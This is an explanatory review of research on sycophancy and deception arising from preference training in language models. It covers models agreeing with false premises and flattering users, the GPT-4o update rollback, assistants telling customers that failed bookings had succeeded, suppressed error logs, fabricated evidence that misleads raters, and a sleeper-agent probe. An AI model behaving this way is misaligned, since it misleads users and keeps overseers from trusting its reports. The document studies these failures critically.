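Votes also depend on what users ask for. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 refusal votes and recalculated the Arena rankings, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models that ranked high on Arena tended to lose more points, which the researchers took as a sign that these models refuse less often.

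### Whether format and directness are part of helpfulness

One could object that much of this is what makes an answer good. A numbered list of stops serves a cyclist planning a coastal tour better than a dense paragraph does, and one Community Alignment rater chose the list for that reason. Someone who asks a plain question usually wants a plain answer. On this view, a reward model that favours lists and directness has learned something true about helpfulness, and it is unfair to call that a bias.

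The objection is strong for format and, up to a point, for length. Readers can tell whether a list is easier to use, so their choice is good evidence that it is. But preference for prose or lists was the most divisive trait in the Community Alignment dataset, where Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, against a strong majority preference for lists. A model trained to maximise one score for everyone will give lists even to the people who prefer paragraphs.

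The objection is much weaker for confidence. An assured tone would help readers if it matched the answer's accuracy, but Hosking's raters missed more errors when the tone was assured. When raters miss an error, their approval is poor evidence of helpfulness, because they would presumably have rated the answer lower had they noticed it.

Whether a trait helps also depends on the prompt. Headings are useful in a long guide but not on a two-line recipe card. A reward model takes the prompt as input and could learn this difference, but only if the comparisons include enough cases where raters reject the answer with the usually preferred trait. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't consistently improve their predictions of raters' choices. They suggest that the answers already reveal most of what the user asked for. That may be true when the user asks for a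 budget trip to Rome, but it is less likely to be true of a word limit, because a reader can't tell from a 150-word answer about bread that the user asked for 30 words.

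## Agreement, praise and user approval

Researchers define sycophancy as endorsing a user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Unlike length, it can't be judged from the answer alone. For example, "Yes, dough has to rise twice" is wrong whoever reads it, but it counts as agreement only if the user already believed it.

The baker's prompt shows how sycophancy can pass for instruction following. The 29-word answer gives her the reason she asked for but doesn't correct her false premise. The model may have produced it because she asked for exactly that, because its training data contained the same mistake, or because training had rewarded agreement. One answer can't show which explanation is right. Experimenters learn more by asking the same question several times and changing only what the user claims to believe.

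### Four tests on five assistants

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy in Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The developers had trained all five models partly on human feedback.

In one test, the user asked a model to comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, sometimes adding an opinion of it or claiming to have written it. The model's comments on the same text were more positive when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

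In another test, assistants answered correctly and then received the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the first.

Even when the user suggested a wrong answer but added "I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. The drop was largest in Llama 2 and smallest in GPT-4.

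The last test used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. The researchers wrote 300 prompts that credited a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the false attribution without correcting it, and ignorance can't explain why. Of the tests, this one is the most similar to the bread question.

The "Are you sure?" test is harder to interpret because a user's doubt is some evidence of a mistake, so a sensible adviser would check. Sharma and colleagues accept that the question of how far a model should defer is nuanced. But apologising for nearly every correct answer is hard to defend as a response to that evidence.

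### Whether raters reward agreement

To find out whether the training data encouraged this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 traits, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a logistic regression to predict raters' choices from the traits. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

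Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, though not always the strongest. No single trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so the same data favoured both agreement and accuracy.

That regression doesn't separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with those who are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) drew this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On a test set of 299 items, the model's grades matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

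The table shows how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

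Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that resisted an invalid moral claim. But Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly where it was least appropriate.

Training can amplify a small preference for agreeable answers, as it can with Arena's preference for formatting. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. If a reward model learned exactly that gap, ideal training at β = 0.2 would raise the more agreeable answer's share from 50% to 85%. The same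 calculation for Community Alignment gives a share of 62% after training.

Most of that extra agreement might be appropriate if the reward model could distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it may instead learn to reward agreement in general, from data in which most of the agreement was deserved. It would then give the same bonus for agreeing with the baker's false premise as for agreeing with a true one.

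### Convincing errors against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also compared well-written falsehoods with the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the user as persuasively as possible.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

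The 95% is weaker evidence about agreement than it seems. People wrote the corrections without supporting detail, while an earlier reward model chose each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Detail and polish could account for much of the difference. The 45% is more informative because both answers gave reasons, although the researchers again selected only the agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. They did this to test against the kind of answer that a very capable but sycophantic model might give.

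Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. These workers hadn't written the prompts and couldn't look anything up, so they may have chosen the agreeing answer only because they believed it (the next section covers raters who can't check an answer). A user who already holds the misconception has another reason to choose the answer that agrees.

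### How a lean among raters reaches the score

Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers give agreement a higher score. For each pair of such answers, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, then average these over the answers the reference model gives. With unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average score if and only if the average log-odds are above zero.

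B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the answers that accept the baker's premise are polite, and raters choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% gush about her insight, and 99% of raters choose the correction instead. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

As in the earlier example with headings, the average predicts only the effect of weak training. If half the answers initially agree with the user and half correct them, ideal training at β = 0.2 raises the share that agree to 87% but nearly eliminates gushing agreement. A developer who watched only for gushing praise would think training had fixed the problem.

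Real reward models don't fit raters' choices perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still gets the higher average score if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting these choices and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, roughly a 55 to 45 lean towards agreement.

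Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter most, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models than data from independent raters. Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give this conjecture mixed support. Arena's voters write their own prompts and rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, but Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations and did not reward such agreement. However, the answers they compared came from a single model and tied on agreeableness in about 70% of pairs, so these raters had fewer chances to show a preference either way.

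### What optimisation does to agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from the 2023 tests and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

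The team then split the prompts by which group of answers had scored higher, and applied best-of-n sampling to a model trained only by imitation. The rate of sycophantic answers rose with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. Part of this result is expected, since best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring answers. The useful finding is that average scores for deliberately written answers from a different model predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in ordinary answers.

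A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the imitation-trained one. The only reported result is for the full set of prompts, so it doesn't show whether the split predicts how reinforcement learning affects each group.

Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 2023. When Claude 2's reward model was used to select among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, the selected answers were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their misattributions. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback to users became more biased, and it repeated their misattributions more often.

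Even where optimisation reduced sycophancy, much of it remained. In one experiment, the team prompted a model to agree with the hardest misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each and used Claude 2's reward model to select one. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, because about three quarters of the misconceptions had at least one truthful answer to choose from.

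The agreement penalty described earlier subtracts a fixed amount from the score of each answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal. The signal could come from a language model acting as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that detects agreement in a model's internal activations.

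The penalty for agreement applies only when the user's belief is false, since otherwise it would mark down answers for agreeing with users who are right. A developer therefore has to judge the belief as well as detect agreement, and a developer who could do that reliably could reward correct answers directly. The penalty seems most practical for training prompts built around known errors, such as a poem attributed to the wrong author. It is less useful for a quarrel between friends, where there is no known correct answer.

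### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a product becoming more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

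OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

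OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and believes that the changes together weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company hasn't published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how changing them could matter. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. With a weight of 0.4 on the thumbs signal, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall, and ideal training at β = 0.2 would reduce the share of flattering answers from 50% to 38%. With a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and the same training would raise that share from 50% to 62%.

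OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The thumbs signal is a plausible contributor, but OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without it, so its account doesn't show how much the signal contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, the small group of users given the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

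Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to offer users an optional trial phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first post, OpenAI had instead promised to revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

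### Return rates and the question of engagement

Later reporting shows that the A/B tests measured whether users came back as well as whether they liked individual answers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers had built many candidate updates and used intelligence and safety tests to narrow them to a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

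The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the HH version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway. Staff who investigated the failure found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The version that replaced HH had the same problem, since Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

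OpenAI has confirmed that thumbs ratings fed into the training reward and that it looked at usage patterns in A/B tests. Employees told the Times that HH did well on daily return rates. In these accounts, neither OpenAI nor the employees said that return rates were themselves part of the reward in reinforcement learning, so the evidence does not establish that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximise engagement.

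Engagement could influence the result even if the models weren't trained on it. Choosing among finished models by how often users return is a form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of answers. With only a handful of candidates, this selects far less strongly than reinforcement learning does, but if validating users makes them come back, it still favours the model that validates them more.

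OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson said that people returning to ChatGPT shows it is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are a poor measure of usefulness when somebody comes back every day to hear that a delusion is true, though they are a reasonable measure for a recipe assistant. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, and that some users complained it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

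### How people respond to approval

Experiments support the idea that people rate validation highly and want more of it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Its 2025 preprint, under the same title, describes the method and two of the experiments in detail.

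In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm their actions about as often as commercial models did, or not to affirm them. People who talked to the affirming version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, measured on seven-point scales. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

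So a company that switched from immediate ratings to a longer-term measure, such as whether people return, might still have the same problem. However, these participants were asked about their intentions after a single conversation, and the study didn't track whether they came back or whether their trust lasted.

Figures on how often models affirm users need careful interpretation. In one test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, so any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even when the forum was too harsh.

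Another test described 6,560 potentially harmful actions, such as deception or self-harm. Models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that explicitly took a side. Only a median of 1,432 answers per model did so, or about 22% of the set. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held under other definitions, including ones that count implicit approval.

### Training directly on users' ratings

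A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a conversation can reveal a great deal about a user who rates the answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies how models trained on user feedback use that information.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. They used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Other language models played four groups of users and supplied the ratings. The first group wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the second wanted their political views confirmed. Users in the third group were considering something risky, such as trying a drug, and tended to give better ratings if they went ahead. The fourth group wanted to book a ticket, but the booking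 tool failed without their knowledge.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and left out the risks of dangerous choices. It also told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

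All users in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking support. The researchers repeated the therapy-style experiment with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give these users harmful advice and almost everyone else suitable advice. The opening text described each user's character, and the result held even when it didn't call the gameable users gullible.

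A small minority of users can be enough because the formula for the ideal policy treats each prompt separately. When the prompt reveals who is asking, other users' sound ratings don't offset the reward for a harmful answer. In this experiment, the trained model learned to distinguish these users, although they were rare enough that training could have missed the difference.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix safety data, including HH-RLHF, into the training data, but this hardly reduced the harm even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without safety data, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. The tests included two from Sharma and colleagues, and the test prompts presumably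 lacked the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and more often steered customers away from booking, a deception that was harder to notice. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

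The study shows what one training method does if some users reward such answers. It can't show how many real users would, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' tastes into their instructions. Williams and colleagues judged that an experiment with real people would be very costly and might be unethical in these settings.

### Newer models and competing definitions

Newer models don't all improve on every kind of sycophancy, partly because the word covers so many behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Although 94.3% of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, the group disagreed about which behaviours qualify. They mostly counted flattery and agreement with a user's position as sycophancy, but not a softened tone or reluctance to criticise.

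Ye and colleagues found that 44 of the papers examined overt agreement with checkable errors, while only one examined subtle deference to a user's abilities. The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice. OpenAI said it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, but ELEPHANT still found the model substantially sycophantic.

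In November 2026, the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини reported on a study from the university in Würzburg in *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*. The researchers wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. Chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine cases out of ten, though some agreed more readily in moral grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, and each test consisted of one question and one answer, so the result is weak evidence about the newest systems or long conversations. БНТ Новини adds that in Google's own tests, the latest Gemini model still missed the company's target for a balanced system.

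### Agreement that doesn't come from raters

Preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They infer that training on internet text and on example answers probably contributes too. People often agree with each other in writing, so a model trained to continue text has plenty of agreement to imitate. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, and Claude 2's reward model didn't remove it.

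Automated judges can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a language model favour agreement when it graded answers by a rubric (a written list of criteria). They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing them. Randomly chosen values moved it in both directions, so the effect depends on what the rubric rewards.

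Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This was the largest effect measured at the point of use, and it involved no training. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised agreement, even when that person wasn't the current user, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. OpenAI had said in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer can therefore train a model on carefully balanced comparisons and still make it more sycophantic by adding a memory feature.

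## Answers that convince raters without being correct

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

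The raters wanted a real grasp, but they could judge only what the camera showed, so they chose clips that appeared to show one. A preference for longer answers or for agreement can't explain this failure.

Written answers have the same problem. A rater can read every word without learning whether a quotation is genuine, a program works on unusual input or bread dough behaves as the answer claims. Raters mark down the mistakes they notice, so training tends to remove those. A mistake they can't notice doesn't lower the policy's reward, and if it makes the answer look better, training makes it more common.

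### What raters believe about what they can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem, which they call partial observability, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The policy sees everything relevant to the task, while the rater sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. The rater compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, with the same logistic noise as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model fitted to these choices learns how good each outcome looks to the rater.

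Let G be the true value of an outcome and G_obs the value the rater expects after seeing the available evidence. The rater can make two kinds of error:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if its average overestimation and average apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and average true value are both lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

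Their main example is an assistant that has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The assistant can log errors as usual or suppress them, and the rater sees only the log. With one choice of the example's numbers, the outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
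| Installation fails, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, error suppressed | −5 | −2 |
| Assistant stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

A suppressed failure and a decision to stop leave the same log. The rater considers them equally likely, so values each at −2, the average of −5 for the failure and 1 for stopping.

Suppose the installation works half the time. With normal logging, the assistant's average reward is 3.5, and the rater judges this correctly. Suppressing errors lowers the average to 3 but makes it look like 4.5. Training on the rater's choices therefore favours suppressing errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation.

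A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater thinks the probability that such a log hides a failure is above 5/6, a suppressed failure looks worse than a logged one, and training favours normal logging. But suspicion can also cause a different error, called overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that the best course is to stop after the driver, for a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that something was hidden values the log from stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly because any failure is visible. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail over stopping after the driver.

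Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in their model when a given state always looks the same to the rater. A policy with the highest possible apparent value but not the highest true value has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than a truly optimal policy that doesn't look the best. Since G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻, the first policy must have a higher average E⁺ than the second (deceptive inflation), a lower average E⁻ (overjustification), or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same choices.

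### Recovering the true value

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could try to work backwards from their choices to the true values. Whether this works depends on which outcomes look alike. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the developer could add 100 to the value of one and subtract 100 from the value of the other without changing any predicted choice. A policy trained on the altered values might suppress errors to gain the extra 100, even though the developer had modelled the rater perfectly.

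In general, let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual steps into the value of a whole sequence, and B the matrix that turns those values into the rater's expectations. Choices determine the true values, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

In words, the condition is that any change to the step rewards that alters the value of some sequence must also alter the value the rater expects given some observation. Lang and colleagues give a second example that meets this condition, in which a quiet, successful installation of NumPy (a package for numerical computing) looks the same as no installation. The value of the quiet success can still be worked out, because the sequences that the rater can identify give enough information about the other steps.

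The researchers tried both approaches in four small simulations. Ordinary reward learning never found the best policy, while learning that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the choices had left the values ambiguous. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, provided there was no ambiguity to begin with.

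That guarantee is hard to use because nobody knows what a rater believes about everything they can't see. Raters also differ in what they believe, and they don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about, or letting raters question the policy about what happened, which works only if the policy's answers are true.

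### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, and 0 otherwise.

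The team then had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. For question answering, 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could write tests and run the code. The raters did not know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

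| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the run with Arena votes. The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the rise. In the run with judged arguments, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

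Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained. They tried at least as hard with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Judging by the raters' comments, the question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the model argued consistently for its choice and supported it with plausible statistics or selected fragments of the passage.

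The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but it was the only one of the two to pass every test its rater wrote.

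A developer can spot padding by reading a few samples. Wen and colleagues point out that the developer may still miss convincing errors this way, because developers, like raters, are people with limited time.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe of the model's activations. An earlier probe had almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) identified the flawed programs of a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write bad code when a trigger appears in the prompt. A similar probe did little better than chance on the preference-trained model's programs, even after the researchers replaced it with a small neural network and searched for the best settings.

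This is a useful warning about testing detectors on artificial cases, but it doesn't show that the model hid something it knew. The sleeper agent writes bad code in response to a trigger it has to recognise, so a probe has something definite to find. A 7-billion-parameter model that fails a hard programming problem may have no internal sign of the failure.

### Hurried raters and weak rewards

The time limits make the results look worse than they would with patient raters. Reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, and these raters had three. Even before the model's preference training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two options. Wen and colleagues reply that much real feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on an answer, which is a fair description of public voting. But the experiment didn't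 vary the time limit, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain if raters had an hour.

In at least one run, time pressure affected the measurement more than the training. The people who provided judgements to train the first question-answering reward model had no time limit, yet that run still led to a large rise in wrong answers that raters approved.

A second objection concerns the programming reward. A policy that earns full marks for passing two easy tests will learn to pass two easy tests, and nobody should be surprised if it learns little else. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because a pilot study showed that raters relied on about 2.4 simple tests of their own per program. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). So it was a decent imitation of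 these raters, though a developer with access to the full set of tests would have no reason to use it. (A later section covers rewards from automatic checks.)

The most damaging criticism came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who read the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They report that the reward model for the question-answering task never received the story that the questions were about, and that the policy received only a heavily truncated version. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.

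If they are right about the missing story, the reward model could judge an argument only by how it read. A policy trained against it would get better at sounding right whichever option it chose, and a policy that had seen only part of the story would often have little else to base its argument on. This would be an extreme form of partial observability caused by a fault in the pipeline, since the raters, unlike the reward model, could open the passage.

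Wen and colleagues included a control that seemed to rule out a faulty implementation. When they trained the model on true correctness instead of the learned reward, it answered correctly more often and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This shows that the optimisation could work when the reward was right, but not that the learned reward models had the information they needed.

The human judgements are still evidence that training can make a model's errors much harder for people to catch, but they are now weak evidence that an ordinary, correctly built pipeline does so. Chandna and colleagues question whether these experiments showed that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, though they don't question the general claim. One failed reproduction after a correction is a good reason not to quote the 24-point rise as a typical effect of RLHF.

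### Claims that stop matching beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied the problem in an artificial shop. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A customer sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant for one with a particular feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, which would satisfy the customer best if it had the feature. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature this often:

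| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability p it gave to the statement being true. They compared p with the claim y it made to the customer, with y = 1 for "true" and y = 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

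BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average values of p when the model outputs "true" and "false", σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of "true" outputs, and r is the ordinary correlation between p and y.

Suppose a model gives five products a 0.9 probability of having a feature and five others 0.1. If it claims the feature only for the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for nine of the ten, the mean probability for products with the claim (μ₁) falls to 0.54, while the mean for those without it (μ₀) stays at 0.1, so r is 0.33 and the index is 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it considered likely would also have an index of 0, because r would be −1. The index therefore measures indifference to truth rather than how often claims are false.

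RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly kept track of the truth but became less committed to reporting it. The claims in the shop support this, though "indifference" may be the wrong word for a model that has learned to say yes. The invented example shows that a strong tendency to give one answer is enough to raise the index. The model's claims also still depended partly on the facts, since it claimed a feature less often when it knew the feature was absent.

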